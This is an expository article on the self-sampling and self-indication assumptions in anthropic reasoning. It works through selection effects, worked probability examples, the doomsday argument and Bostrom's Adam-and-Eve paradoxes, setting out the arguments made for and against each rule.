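# The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, and what they would have an AI believe

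## Reasoning from the fact that one exists

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) are rival rules for drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists and finds oneself in a particular place. They belong to a field called anthropic reasoning, a misleading name because the reasoning applies to any observer, including an extraterrestrial or a thinking machine. The two rules agree on many simple questions, but their answers can differ by enormous factors on others, including how large the universe is and how long humanity will last. Philosophers, statisticians and cosmologists still dispute which rule to follow, if either.

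### Selection effects

*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002) opens with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches. The catch is good evidence that the pond holds few small fish if the net takes fish of all sizes, but it is no evidence if small fish slip through the mesh, because it would then look the same however many small fish the pond held. This distortion is called a selection effect. It arises when the method of collecting data captures only part of what is there, and anyone who ignores it will misread the result.

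An observation selection effect is a distortion in data that arises because somebody has to exist to observe them. Bostrom's main illustration is the fact that intelligent life arose on Earth. This does not show that intelligent life arises on most planets like Earth, because however rare such life may be, anyone who asks the question will find that their own planet produced some. The observation fits the hypotheses that life is common and that life is rare equally well, so long as both make it practically certain that intelligent life arises somewhere. More observations of the same sort would not help. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey that asks every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. Every species would answer yes, and we would learn nothing from it about how easily life evolves, since the barren planets have nobody to reply. The observation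 does count against the hypothesis that life is so improbable that it would most likely have arisen nowhere, because on that hypothesis we should have expected no observations at all.

### Uncertainty about one's own place

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability from 0 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, credences should change with evidence by multiplying each hypothesis's prior (the credence it had beforehand) by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true), then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The rule itself is not in dispute here. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) say the difficulty lies in the likelihood, because it is not obvious what probability a hypothesis gives to evidence such as "I exist, and I am here".

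Part of the reason is that the word "I" carries an unusual kind of information. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, and a full description of the world may not settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts a well-known case from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

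In real life, people are unsure both what the world is like and where they are in it, and the two uncertainties interact. If some possible worlds contain one person in my position and others contain ten, then what I think about my position affects what I should think about the world. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) are competing accounts of how one should affect the other.

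### The two rules

Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random sample from the observers in your reference class in the actual world, whichever world that is. The reference class is the set of observers you count yourself among, and deciding who belongs in it is one of SSA's main difficulties. Some versions of SSA count observer-moments, short stretches of one observer's experience, instead of whole lives. Under SIA, you weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who might be you.

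Both can be put as formulas. Let P(w) be the prior of a world w, meaning the credence it deserves on ordinary evidence before anyone thinks about who they are in it. Let n(w) be the number of observers in w who have exactly my evidence, and R(w) the number of members of my reference class in w. Then:

SSA: new credence in w ∝ P(w) × n(w) / R(w)

SIA: new credence in w ∝ P(w) × n(w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One calculates the right-hand side for every candidate world and divides each result by the total. Within each world, both rules split that world's credence equally among the n(w) people who might be me.

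The fraction in the SSA formula is the chance that a random member of the reference class would have my evidence. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes the same procedure in two steps. One uses the standard probabilities for which world is actual, then treats only one's position within that world as randomly selected. Population size therefore makes no difference by itself, since doubling both the number of people who share my evidence and the size of the reference class leaves the fraction unchanged.

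In the SIA formula, the number of people in a world does not cancel out. The rationale is that a particular person is more likely to exist in a world with more people. Suppose that each of n people has the same tiny chance ε of being me, with my memories and my history. The chance that at least one of them is me is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which for very small ε is almost exactly nε. Ten times as many people make my existence ten times as likely, and ε drops out when we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

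*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) distinguishes SSA from SIA by the alternative each assigns to having one's evidence. Under SSA, the alternative is that a different member of the reference class was sampled, while under SIA it is that the observer with this evidence does not exist.

In both rules, "random" need only describe a lack of knowledge, so neither requires a real lottery that assigns observers their places in the universe. Bostrom says he is not proposing a "time-travelling stochastic stork", and Brewer and colleagues compare sampling to a game show in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. A contestant can sensibly give each door a probability of 1/3 without believing that anyone used a random device to place the prize. Brewer and colleagues also give an example that avoids the oddity of imagining oneself before one knew who one was. A professor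 writes a computer program to draw conclusions from its user's memories. If the world contains N observers, the professor cannot predict which of them will be using the program.

SSA and SIA already disagree about life on other planets. Suppose that intelligent life arises either on every Earth-like planet or on one in a thousand, and that there are so many planets that observers are certain to exist either way. Under SSA, as in Bostrom's treatment, my existence favours neither hypothesis, because the number of observers who might be me grows in proportion to the reference class. Bostrom holds that existing counts against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers in one's reference class, and adds that "that's as far as it goes". SIA goes further and also favours hypotheses with more observers, so it multiplies the odds in favour of common life by a thousand.

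### A coin and eleven possible places

A small example shows the disagreement. A machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person in room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates ten people, one in each of rooms 1 to 10. The rooms look alike from inside, and everyone knows the set-up. A person wakes in one of the rooms. What should her credence be that the coin landed heads? Later she opens the door and sees that its number is 1. What should her credence be now?

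Each world has a prior of 1/2, and the reference class is everyone the machine makes. Before she sees the number, n and R are both 1 in the heads world and both 10 in the tails world. Under SSA, the products 1/2 × 1/1 and 1/2 × 10/10 are equal, so her credence in heads is 1/2. Under SIA, the products are 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 10, so her credence in heads is 1/11.

Seeing the number rules out rooms 2 to 10. Only one person in the tails world now shares her evidence, although the reference class there still has ten members. Under SSA the products become 1/2 for heads and 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20 for tails, so her credence in heads rises to 10/11. Under SIA both products become 1/2, so her credence in heads rises to 1/2.

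She reaches the same result by spreading her credence over the eleven places where she might be and then eliminating those that don't match her door number.

| Rule | Heads, room 1 | Tails, each of rooms 1 to 10 | Credence in heads before she knows her room | Credence in heads after she learns it is room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/20 | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| SIA | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/2 |

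Before she opens the door, SSA gives her even odds, which looks like common sense. The coin was fair, somebody was going to wake in a plain room however it landed, and nothing she can see points to tails. SSA looks odd once she opens the door. Room 1 is occupied on either outcome, so finding herself in it hardly seems to be evidence about the coin, yet she is now ten to one in favour of heads. (Her defence would be that if the coin had landed tails, she would probably have been in some other room.) Under SIA, the odd result comes earlier, because she is ten to one in favour of tails after seeing only a plain room, which she could have seen on either outcome. Once she knows her room number, her odds become even, as most people would expect with a fair coin.

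She cannot coherently combine SSA's answer of 1/2 before she looks at the door with SIA's answer of 1/2 after she finds a 1 on it. Bostrom calls this combination the "naïve" model and shows that it is incoherent in a smaller version of the example, Incubator, in which the machine makes either one man or two. The same argument applies to the ten-room version. If she finds any number from 2 to 10, her credence in heads falls to 0. Her credence before looking must equal the average of her possible credences after looking, weighted by how likely she thinks each result. So if there is any chance that the door will rule out heads, finding a 1 must raise her credence in heads. If she starts at 1/2 she must end above it, and if she ends at 1/2 she must have started below it. Both rules meet this requirement. Under SSA she gives room 1 a probability of 11/20, and 11/20 × 10/11 = 1/2, while under SIA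 she gives it 2/11, and 2/11 × 1/2 = 1/11. Anyone who rejects the strange answer that one rule gives must accept a strange answer at the other stage, or somewhat strange answers at both.

Both assumptions give stranger results as the number of people on tails grows. If tails makes N people, SSA gives a credence in heads of N/(N + 1) once a person knows that she is in room 1, and SIA gives a credence in heads of 1/(N + 1) before she knows anything about her room. With a million people on tails, a follower of SSA who learns that she is in room 1 becomes almost certain of heads, and a follower of SIA is almost certain of tails on waking. Bostrom objects to SIA by loading the coin. If tails has only one chance in a thousand and makes a million people, a follower of SIA still favours tails by about a thousand to one, though she has observed nothing that makes it hard to believe that she is alone.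 SSA gives an equally extreme result if heads has one chance in a thousand and tails makes a million people, since a follower of SSA who finds herself in room 1 still favours heads by about a thousand to one.

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) poses a puzzle of the same form, with wakings in place of people. Researchers wake a sleeper once or twice, depending on a coin toss.

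### Where the rules and their names come from

The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974 and devised the doomsday argument, according to which our birth rank (our position in the order of all humans ever born) is evidence against a very large total number of humans. Carter never published the argument, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to discuss it in print. According to Bostrom, Dennis Dieks used something like SIA against the argument in 1992, although Dieks (2007) stresses that the change of credence he defends does not depend on that assumption. Bostrom named both assumptions. He proposed SSA as a new principle in his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), and presented SIA alongside it in his 2002 book in order to reject SIA.

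The meaning of "SIA" has since changed. In *Anthropic Bias*, it is the premise that one's existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. The book adds this premise to SSA, and labels the model of the Incubator case that uses both "SSA & SIA". Most later writers use "SIA" for the two together. *Self-Indication Assumption*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, notes the change in a footnote and defines SIA as reasoning as if one were randomly selected from all possible observers.

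The combination of Bostrom's premise and SSA deserves its own name because the result doesn't depend on the reference class, provided the class includes everyone who might be me. Bostrom's premise multiplies the prior of each world, P(w), by the number of observers in it, which is R(w) if they all belong to the reference class. SSA then multiplies by n(w)/R(w). The two R(w)s cancel, leaving P(w) × n(w), the SIA formula above.

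Some writers still use the older sense of SIA. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) treats SIA as something one might accept in addition to SSA, and Brewer and colleagues write of applying "SIA and SSA together". A critic who attacks "SIA" in Bostrom's sense is attacking the added premise, while a defender of SIA in the current sense need not think of herself as using SSA.

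## The case for self-sampling

The main defenders of reasoning in line with SSA are Bostrom and John Leslie, though Leslie never stated the rule and only relied on something like it. Both appeal to thought experiments in which SSA seems to give the right answer, and Bostrom adds that science needs some such rule. In his doctoral thesis, Bostrom thinks it is enough if many intelligent people, on reflection, have credences that fit SSA, and he does not insist that rationality strictly requires it.

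### The Dungeon

Bostrom's basic example comes from *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. The world consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Each prisoner knows this but doesn't know the colour of his own cell. Bostrom holds that each should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, because 90% of the prisoners are in blue cells. He reports that most people he has asked agree.

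Bostrom defends the 90% answer with an argument from betting. If every prisoner bets on blue, 90 of them win, whereas if they all toss coins, about 50 do. He admits that this argument is incomplete, because a rule that produces many winners is not always one that a person has reason to follow. If the prisoners all followed a list that gave the correct bet for each of them by name, all 100 would win, but no prisoner could tell the correct list from the wrong ones. Counting winners also doesn't show that the credence should be 90% rather than 100%, since prisoners who were certain of blue would win just as often.

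The exact figure comes from the odds at which the prisoners would bet. They all have the same evidence, so we can assume they have the same credence that their own cell is blue. If it is 50%, each will pay 50 pence for a ticket worth £1 if his cell is red, and a bookmaker who sells a hundred of these tickets collects £50 and pays out £10. If it is 95%, the bookmaker can sell tickets on blue for 95 pence each, collecting £95 and paying out £90. A credence of 90% is the only one that doesn't let the bookmaker guarantee a profit from the group. Bostrom also gives an argument that doesn't involve betting. If all hundred cells were blue, each prisoner could deduce that his own was blue, so it is plausible that his credence should rise gradually towards 100% as the number of blue cells increases from 90 to 100.

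Leslie's examples, which Bostrom quotes, extend this reasoning to people who live at different times and differ from one another. In the one Bostrom calls Emeralds, three people receive emeralds in one century, and five thousand others receive them several centuries later. Someone who has an emerald but does not know which century she lives in should bet on the later one. If every recipient did so, five thousand would win and three would lose. Under SSA, her credence that she lives in the later century is 5,000/5,003, or about 99.9%.

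In Two Batches, the small group is all of one sex and the large group all of the other. A woman who learns that she belongs to one of the groups should conclude that the large group is almost certainly female. Leslie considers the objection that her genes are female, so she would have been female whichever group was large. He rejects it because if everyone in both groups bet that the large group shared their sex, five thousand people would again be right and three would be wrong.

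In each of these examples, the number of people is the same on every hypothesis, so SSA and SIA give the same answers and the examples support both rules equally. Bostrom uses the Incubator case to extend SSA to populations of uncertain size, but he sets SIA aside there, and the argument gives no reason to prefer SSA over SIA.

### Freak observers

Bostrom's scientific argument starts from the possibility that the universe is extremely large. Black holes give off radiation at random, and there is a minute chance that one will emit a working brain with any particular set of experiences, such as the false impression of having just read a dial. Given enough black holes, such "freak observers" will almost certainly make every possible observation between them. The fact that somebody observed a certain result then supports no theory over any other, because every theory predicts that somebody would.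 Neal points out that ordinary experiments raise the same problem. They sometimes mislead by chance, so in a large enough universe somebody will have obtained a convincing but false measurement of almost any quantity.

Bostrom (2005) illustrates the problem with the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the big bang. We measure it at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and he asks why we can reject a theory on which it is 3.1. He suggests in a footnote that a constant, such as a particle's half-life, would make a neater example, because the background's temperature changes as the universe ages.

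Suppose one theory puts a particle's half-life at ten minutes, another puts it at twelve, and the two are equally probable before we measure it. Under either theory, a trillion observers measure the half-life, and one in a million of them gets the other theory's value because of a faulty instrument, bad luck or a freakish origin. We measure ten minutes.

| | If the half-life is ten minutes | If the half-life is twelve minutes |
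|---|---|---|
| Observers who measure ten minutes | 999,999,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability that somebody measures ten minutes | practically 1 | practically 1 |
| Probability that a random observer measures ten minutes | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

If our evidence is only that somebody measured ten minutes, the odds between the theories stay even. But we have the stronger evidence that *we* measured ten minutes. Under each theory, SSA gives this evidence a probability equal to the proportion of observers who share it, so the odds become 999,999 to 1 in favour of ten minutes.

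SSA and SIA both solve the freak-observer problem, so the argument does not favor one over the other. Under SIA we weight each theory by the number of observers who measured ten minutes, which gives odds of 999,999,000,000 to 1,000,000, or 999,999 to 1, the same as under SSA. Neal, who prefers a different rule from either, also accepts that SSA deals with freak observers with or without SIA. The two assumptions give different odds only if the theories also predict different numbers of observers. If the twelve-minute universe had ten times as many observers, with the same rate of error, the odds under SSA would not change, while under SIA they would fall to about 100,000 to 1. The argument shows that science needs some rule about which observation is likely to be ours, and SSA is one candidate.

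SSA also needs misleading observations to be rare and the reference class to include some people whose evidence differs from ours. In *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, Bostrom argues that misleading observations are rare, with trillions of ordinary observations for each one made by a freak observer. If the reference class contained only people who measured ten minutes, all its members would have our evidence under both theories, and we would learn nothing from the measurement. According to *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a class only slightly wider than that is enough.

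The problem is most pressing in an infinite universe, but there the proportion of observers who measure ten minutes is one infinite number divided by another. Bostrom suggests taking the proportion within a finite region and letting the region grow, but he grants that this does not always give an answer. He imagines a world with a single observer who sees one thing for a day, another for two days, the first thing again for four days, and so on, doubling forever. The proportion of time the observer has spent seeing either thing keeps swinging between about a third and two-thirds.

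### Why a larger population earns no bonus

Defenders of SSA count it as an advantage that the assumption never favours a world merely for having more people. Bostrom explains this as two effects that cancel. Adding people to the reference class makes it more likely that someone in it will have exactly my experiences, but less likely that I am that person. Until I learn something about my place in the world, my credences about its size therefore remain the ones I had from physics.

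A cosmological example from *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, given here with invented numbers, shows the effect of this neutrality. Suppose a physical constant could have had any of a thousand equally likely values. On one theory there is a single universe, and on a rival theory there are a great many, with the values spread evenly among them. If life is possible only at the value we observe, a single universe had one chance in a thousand of containing observers, while many universes would almost certainly contain some, all of whom would see our value. The odds therefore shift by a factor of a thousand towards many universes. If life is possible at every value, the odds don't shift, because a single universe had one chance in a thousand of having our value, and with many universes only one observer in a thousand sees it. Under SIA, the theory of many universes would gain in both cases,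 because it implies that more people see what we see.

SSA is not biased towards small populations either. Bostrom warns against this misreading in *Observation Selection Theory*, another chapter of the book. The woman in the ten-room example favours the smaller population only once she learns she is in room 1. The doomsday argument depends on the same kind of shift, with an early birth in place of a low room number.

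### From observers to observer-moments

SSA in its simple form counts whole lives, so it cannot handle uncertainty about what time it is. Bostrom's example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in room 1 and then one hour in room 2. Posters in both rooms explain this, but he cannot remember how long he has been there or whether he has moved. Because he is the only observer, reasoning as if he were randomly chosen from all observers does not help him work out which room he is in now. Bostrom thinks he should have a credence of 2/3 in room 1, for the same reasons that support 90% in the Dungeon.

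To get this result, Bostrom proposes the strong self-sampling assumption, under which observers reason as if their present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. As long as all moments are equally long, room 1 contains twice as many of them, whether each lasts five seconds or an hour. Bostrom suggests measuring a moment's length by the amount of thought and experience in it rather than by clock time. If two similar minds ran on computers of different speeds, the faster computer would then produce more observer-moments per second.

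Counting moments can change the answer even when there are several observers. Suppose that one person spends two hours in room 1 and another spends one hour in room 2, both in the dark and with no sense of how long they have been there. Each should have a credence of 1/2 that they are in room 1 if we count people, but 2/3 if we count moments. Bostrom argues for 2/3 by imagining that both must bet on their location every five minutes, so 24 of the 36 bets come from room 1.

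The most important change for Bostrom is that a person can now belong to different reference classes at different times. In the ten-room example, suppose everyone spends an hour not knowing her room number and then an hour knowing it. If all these moments belong to one class, the moments of knowing that one is in room 1 make up 1/2 of the class on heads and 1/20 on tails, so the credence in heads is 10/11, as before. But Bostrom uses the Incubator to argue that someone who has learned the answer is in an importantly different state from someone who is still wondering, and may belong to a separate class. Everyone in that class then has the same evidence on either outcome, so the credence in heads after seeing the number is 1/2.

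Her credence in heads was also 1/2 before she saw the number, so Bostrom has arrived at the pair of answers that he earlier called incoherent. He maintains that they only appear to violate Bayesian updating, because she has different information about her position in time at the two moments, and he thinks there is more than one reasonable way to weigh such information. The view still has a considerable drawback. Before she looks, the woman thinks heads is ten times as likely as tails if her room is number 1, yet when she sees the 1 she thinks they are equally likely. The view does let Bostrom avoid the conclusion of the doomsday argument, which requires early and late people to share a reference class, though he concedes that the choice of class may be partly subjective.

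### The missing random draw

The most common objection to SSA is that nobody drew us at random. A pollster can treat a sample as typical because she knows how she chose it, but no known process assigned observers to their places in the universe, so it is unclear why I should think I am typical of them. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) develops the objection by removing the observers from the examples. If three green balls came from one group and five thousand from another, and I hold a green ball of unknown origin, I will guess that it came from the larger group, just as in Emeralds. Burock concludes that these puzzles concern any unknown selection process, and that probability theory has no general answer to them. One example is Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed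 in it. The answer can be 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord.

Defenders of SSA reply that the prisoners in the Dungeon do not need a random draw either. Bostrom allows that they may have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe, or that the laws of nature may dictate who appears in which cell. As long as no prisoner can work out what the laws imply about him, they all have the same evidence. Each prisoner then has no reason to think himself more likely than the others to be in a red cell, and since ten in a hundred of them are, his credence that he is in one should be 10%.

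The reply is convincing for the Dungeon, where the prisoners are easy to count and all have the same evidence. It is less convincing when there is more than one kind of thing to count. The two people in the dark rooms get 1/2 or 2/3 depending on whether they count people or moments, which is a mild form of Bertrand's problem. Symmetry is also no reason to prefer SSA to SIA, since both rules divide a world's credence equally among the people who share my evidence.

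SSA goes beyond symmetry when it compares me with people whose evidence differs from mine. Bostrom acknowledges that the rule is meant to apply even to someone who was never ignorant of who he is. In the Incubator, Bostrom can derive each man's credence in the light from his credence in the dark, because each man spends some time in the dark before he sees his beard. Real people have never been ignorant of their place in history in this way, but the doomsday argument requires us to reason as if we had been and then learned which century we live in.

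## The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument applies SSA to the whole of human history. It treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, with our birth rank as the evidence. If the total runs to hundreds of trillions, we were born unusually early, but if humanity dies out fairly soon, our birth rank is typical. According to the argument, we should therefore be much more pessimistic about humanity's survival than we would be from studying asteroids, wars and plagues.

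### The Carter-Leslie version

Murtagh's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* introduces the idea with two drums of numbered tickets, one holding a hundred and the other a billion. A blindfolded person draws number 14 from one of the drums. The chance of drawing that ticket is 1 in 100 from the small drum and 1 in a billion from the large one, so the draw favours the small drum by ten million to one.

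Carter and Leslie reason about people in the same way. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) compares the hypothesis that there will have been 200 billion humans in total with the hypothesis that there will have been 200 trillion. Suppose a woman has looked into every known threat to humanity and is still fairly optimistic, with a credence of 5% in the smaller total and 95% in the larger. She then considers that about 117 billion humans have been born so far, which makes her roughly the 117 billionth. If she is a random draw from all humans who will ever live, she is equally likely to have any birth rank, so the chance that she has this one is 1 divided by the total.

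| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Probability of her birth rank | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Product, leaving out a common factor of 1 in 200 trillion | 50 | 0.95 |
| New credence | 50/50.95, or 98.1% | 0.95/50.95, or 1.9% |

Her odds were 19 to 1 in favour of the larger total, and they are now about 53 to 1 in favour of the smaller. They shifted by a factor of 1,000, the ratio of the two totals. Her exact rank makes no difference as long as it is below 200 billion, so Bostrom, who put the number of births so far at 60 billion, also arrives at 98%. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, points out that the smaller total ends up nearly certain unless its prior was about one in a thousand or less. With a prior of one in a thousand, its probability rises to about 50%.

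The same method works for any number of candidate totals. She multiplies the prior of each total N that is at least as large as her rank by 1/N. If she began with equal credence in totals of 200 billion, 2 trillion, 20 trillion and 200 trillion, her new credences would be in the ratio 1,000:100:10:1, and the smallest total would have about 90%.

The conclusion is about how many people there will be, not when they will die out. Bostrom notes that humanity could last a very long time with a dwindling population, or could develop into beings who fall outside the reference class. The argument also requires the woman to know her approximate rank. Until she takes it into account, SSA leaves her at 5% and 95%, because it never favours a total for its size alone. Bradley Monton tried to construct a doomsday argument for people who do not know their rank, but *No doomsday argument without knowledge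 of birth rank* (Bradley 2005) argues that the attempt fails.

Bostrom adds that the argument doesn't work even on its own terms if there are many extraterrestrial civilisations. Suppose that the reference class includes a billion billion aliens as well as all humans. The chance that a random member is the 117 billionth human is then almost the same whether there are 200 billion humans or 200 trillion. A larger human population makes a random member more likely to be human, which makes up for the lower chance that a random human is such an early one. Olum finds this strange, because it makes our estimate of our future depend on whether there is life in parts of the universe that could never affect us.

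### Gott's version

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently arrived at a similar argument. He assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment in its lifetime, so there is a 95% chance that we are seeing it in the middle 95% of that lifetime. If the total lifetime is T, the time already passed then lies between 0.025T and 0.975T, so the time remaining is between 1/39 of the time passed and 39 times the time passed. Gott took the human species to be about 200,000 years old, which gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

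Murtagh mentions Gott's visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969. The wall was then eight years old, so the method gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, which is between a third of its age and three times its age. It came down 20 years later. But the date a tourist arrives has nothing to do with how long the wall will stand, and how long it stands does not affect how many possible Gotts there are. SSA and SIA disagree about whether we can treat our births like a tourist's visit.

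Two articles in *Scientific American* in 2026 used births instead of years. Bischoff (2026), in *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, reasons that we can be 95% confident of not being among the first 5% of humans. If so, the total number of humans ever born will be less than twenty times the 117 billion births so far, or 2.34 trillion. That leaves about 2.22 trillion births, which would take about 17,100 years at 130 million a year. Murtagh applies the same reasoning to the middle 50% of humans and gets a total of between 156 and 468 billion. At 132 million births a year, the last human would be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now.

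The forecast depends heavily on whether we count births or years. Bischoff's range has only an upper limit, but applying Gott's two-sided 95% range to births gives an upper limit of 39 times 117 billion further births, or about 35,000 years at the present rate. Applying it to years gives an upper limit of 7.8 million years. A random person is more likely than a random year to fall in a crowded century like ours, because most years belong to the long prehistory when few people were alive. Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random observer, which is a reason to count births.

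Gott's version also differs from Carter and Leslie's in its prior. The woman in the Carter-Leslie version starts with credences based on what she knows about threats to humanity, so someone with different knowledge would reach a different answer. Gott's intervals are the same whatever the threats are. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to choosing a prior in which the credence in a total N is proportional to 1/N. Multiplying by the likelihood, also 1/N, gives credences proportional to 1/N². The probability that the total exceeds some number x is then r/x, where r is one's birth rank, so the chance of a total above 20r is 1/20, which is Bischoff's 5%.

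Bostrom sees no need to accept this prior. He reports Leslie's argument that if humanity survives long enough to settle other planets, it will probably last for a very long time in very large numbers. The plausible totals would then be either small or enormous, which is closer to the pair of hypotheses in the table above than to Gott's smooth curve. The 95% figure is true of humans as a group. If everyone who ever lives guesses that the total is less than twenty times their own rank, 95% of them will be right. But that doesn't mean a person with particular knowledge of the risks should be 95% confident. Someone whose prior for the smaller total was one in a thousand ends up at even odds, and Gott's method doesn't take her knowledge into account.

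### How self-indication cancels the shift

Under SIA, the same woman ends up where she started. Write P(N) for the prior of a total N and r for her birth rank. Her credences before and after she learns her rank are:

Before: credence in N ∝ P(N) × N

Chance of rank r if the total is N: 1/N

After: credence in N ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N)

The factor N comes from her existence, since under SIA she is more likely to exist in a larger population, and the factor 1/N comes from her rank. They cancel for every total large enough to include her, whatever the prior. With the figures above, SIA first multiplies the odds for 200 trillion by 1,000, from 19:1 to 19,000:1. Learning her rank then divides them by 1,000, which returns her credence in the larger total to 95%.

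Olum concludes that the chance of humanity dying out soon is whatever we would estimate from the actual dangers. The cancellation also undoes Gott's forecast. A prior proportional to 1/N would stay proportional to 1/N, and since those credences add up to infinity when there is no limit on N, they give no interval at all. (SIA can still support a gloomy forecast by another route, through what it implies about how many civilisations reach our stage and get no further.)

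The cancellation is exact, but it counts in favour of SIA only if the doomsday argument is wrong. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* (Ćirković 2001) examines several arguments for SIA and finds each flawed or inconclusive. Replying to Olum in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) say that a developed theory of selection effects allows one to reject both the doomsday argument and SIA. They need this third option because the reasoning behind the doomsday argument has consequences much harder to accept than an early end to humanity.

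### Adam, Eve and the deer

Olum describes a gambler who is about to throw a pair of fair dice. If she wins, she will spend the money on something that increases the number of people who will ever live, such as space colonies. Under SSA, she should therefore think that the dice are less likely to fall in her favour, because a win would make her one of the earliest humans.

Bostrom's examples are more extreme. He sets them in a simplified world where the only observers are human and the reference class is all of them. In Serpent's Advice, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will be expelled from Eden and have billions of descendants. A serpent argues that they need not worry. If Eve does not conceive, they will be the only humans, so they are certain to be the first two. If she does conceive and the eventual total is two billion, the chance of being one of the first two is one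 in a billion. Even if biology gives her an even chance of conceiving, SSA therefore lowers her credence that she will conceive to about one in a billion. Bostrom adds that her credence would still be negligible however many medical statistics she had about conception.

In Lazy Adam, Adam and Eve have a foolproof way of producing a child. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Suppose the ordinary chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand, and a child would again lead to two billion people.

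If a deer comes: 1/10,000 × 1

If no deer comes: 9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000

The first product is about 100,000 times the second, so Adam can be almost certain that a deer is on its way. The same reasoning seems to work on the past as well. In Eve's Card Trick, Adam has already shuffled a pack of cards, and the couple resolve to have a child unless the top card is the queen of spades. They can then be almost certain that the top card is the queen of spades.

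*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (Adelstein 2024) sets a version of the problem in our own time. In its thought experiment Future Graham's Number, a machine will give humanity a future with more than Graham's number of people unless the next hundred hands in a certain poker game are all royal flushes. The chance of a hundred royal flushes in a row is about 1 in 10⁵⁸¹. Graham's number is so much larger than 10⁵⁸¹ that the chance of being among the first 117 billion out of that many people is far smaller still. Anyone who accepts the doomsday argument should therefore confidently expect the flushes.

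In these examples, the gambler knows the physical chances as well as anyone could before the dice are rolled or the cards are dealt. Under SSA, she should still change her credence because of how many people would be born afterwards. Under SIA, she should not, because the cancellation works for dice and deer just as it does for extinction. Adelstein thinks it obvious that planning to have a great many descendants would not reliably prevent pregnancy, even for the first two people.

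### Whether Adam is only unlucky

Bostrom defends SSA by arguing that it gives Adam no power over deer and does not imply that any deer would come. He imagines an outsider, not in the reference class, who knows everything Adam knows about Adam's world except facts such as "I am Adam". The outsider puts the chance of a deer coming at the ordinary one in ten thousand. Adam's credence differs because he has different information, and at least one of them will turn out to be mistaken.

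Bostrom uses a theory of David Lewis's to work out what would have happened if Adam had tried his scheme. Among the possible worlds in which Adam makes his resolution, we look for the one most similar to the actual world in its laws and its history up to that morning. Nothing in those laws or that history would send a deer past the cave, so Adam would almost certainly have gone hungry, even though he was rational to expect a meal. He could follow this reasoning but couldn't use it, because it depends on the premise that later people exist, which we know and he doesn't. In Bostrom's comparison, Adam's resolution indicates a deer without causing one to appear, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it.

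Bostrom answers the objection that SSA misleads Adam by arguing that any rule about probability will mislead some of its users. In the Dungeon, the ten prisoners in red cells all guess wrongly, and nobody blames the rule. The first two humans are also in a very unusual position. He concedes that the comparison is not exact, because the Dungeon holds a hundred prisoners whatever happens, while the number of people in Adam's world is itself in question.

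Bostrom applies the same defence to a case that people could one day bring about. In 2100 an all-powerful world government, UN++, learns of a 90% chance that a nearby gamma-ray burst will damage human settlements. It decides that if the burst happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever have lived by some factor. If the factor is 1,000, SSA lowers the probability of the burst from 90% to about 0.9%. Bostrom says this gives us no reason to think we have power over gamma-ray bursts now, because we will almost certainly never set up such a government. He argues that if we learned the plan was in place, we should expect the burst not to happen, but it doesn't follow that if we had adopted the plan, the burst would not have happened. Olum calls this "rather strange argumentation" and thinks it simpler to reject the reasoning that made it necessary.

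The two claims are consistent, so Bostrom has an answer to the charge of magic. Adelstein objects instead that Adam's expectation is unreasonable whether or not it comes true. Suppose a theory of probability implied that people who feel lucky should be 90% confident that a coin will land heads. The theory would be flawed because feeling lucky is no reason to expect heads, not because some of those people would lose their bets. Likewise, on Adelstein's view, a plan to have descendants is no reason to expect a deer.

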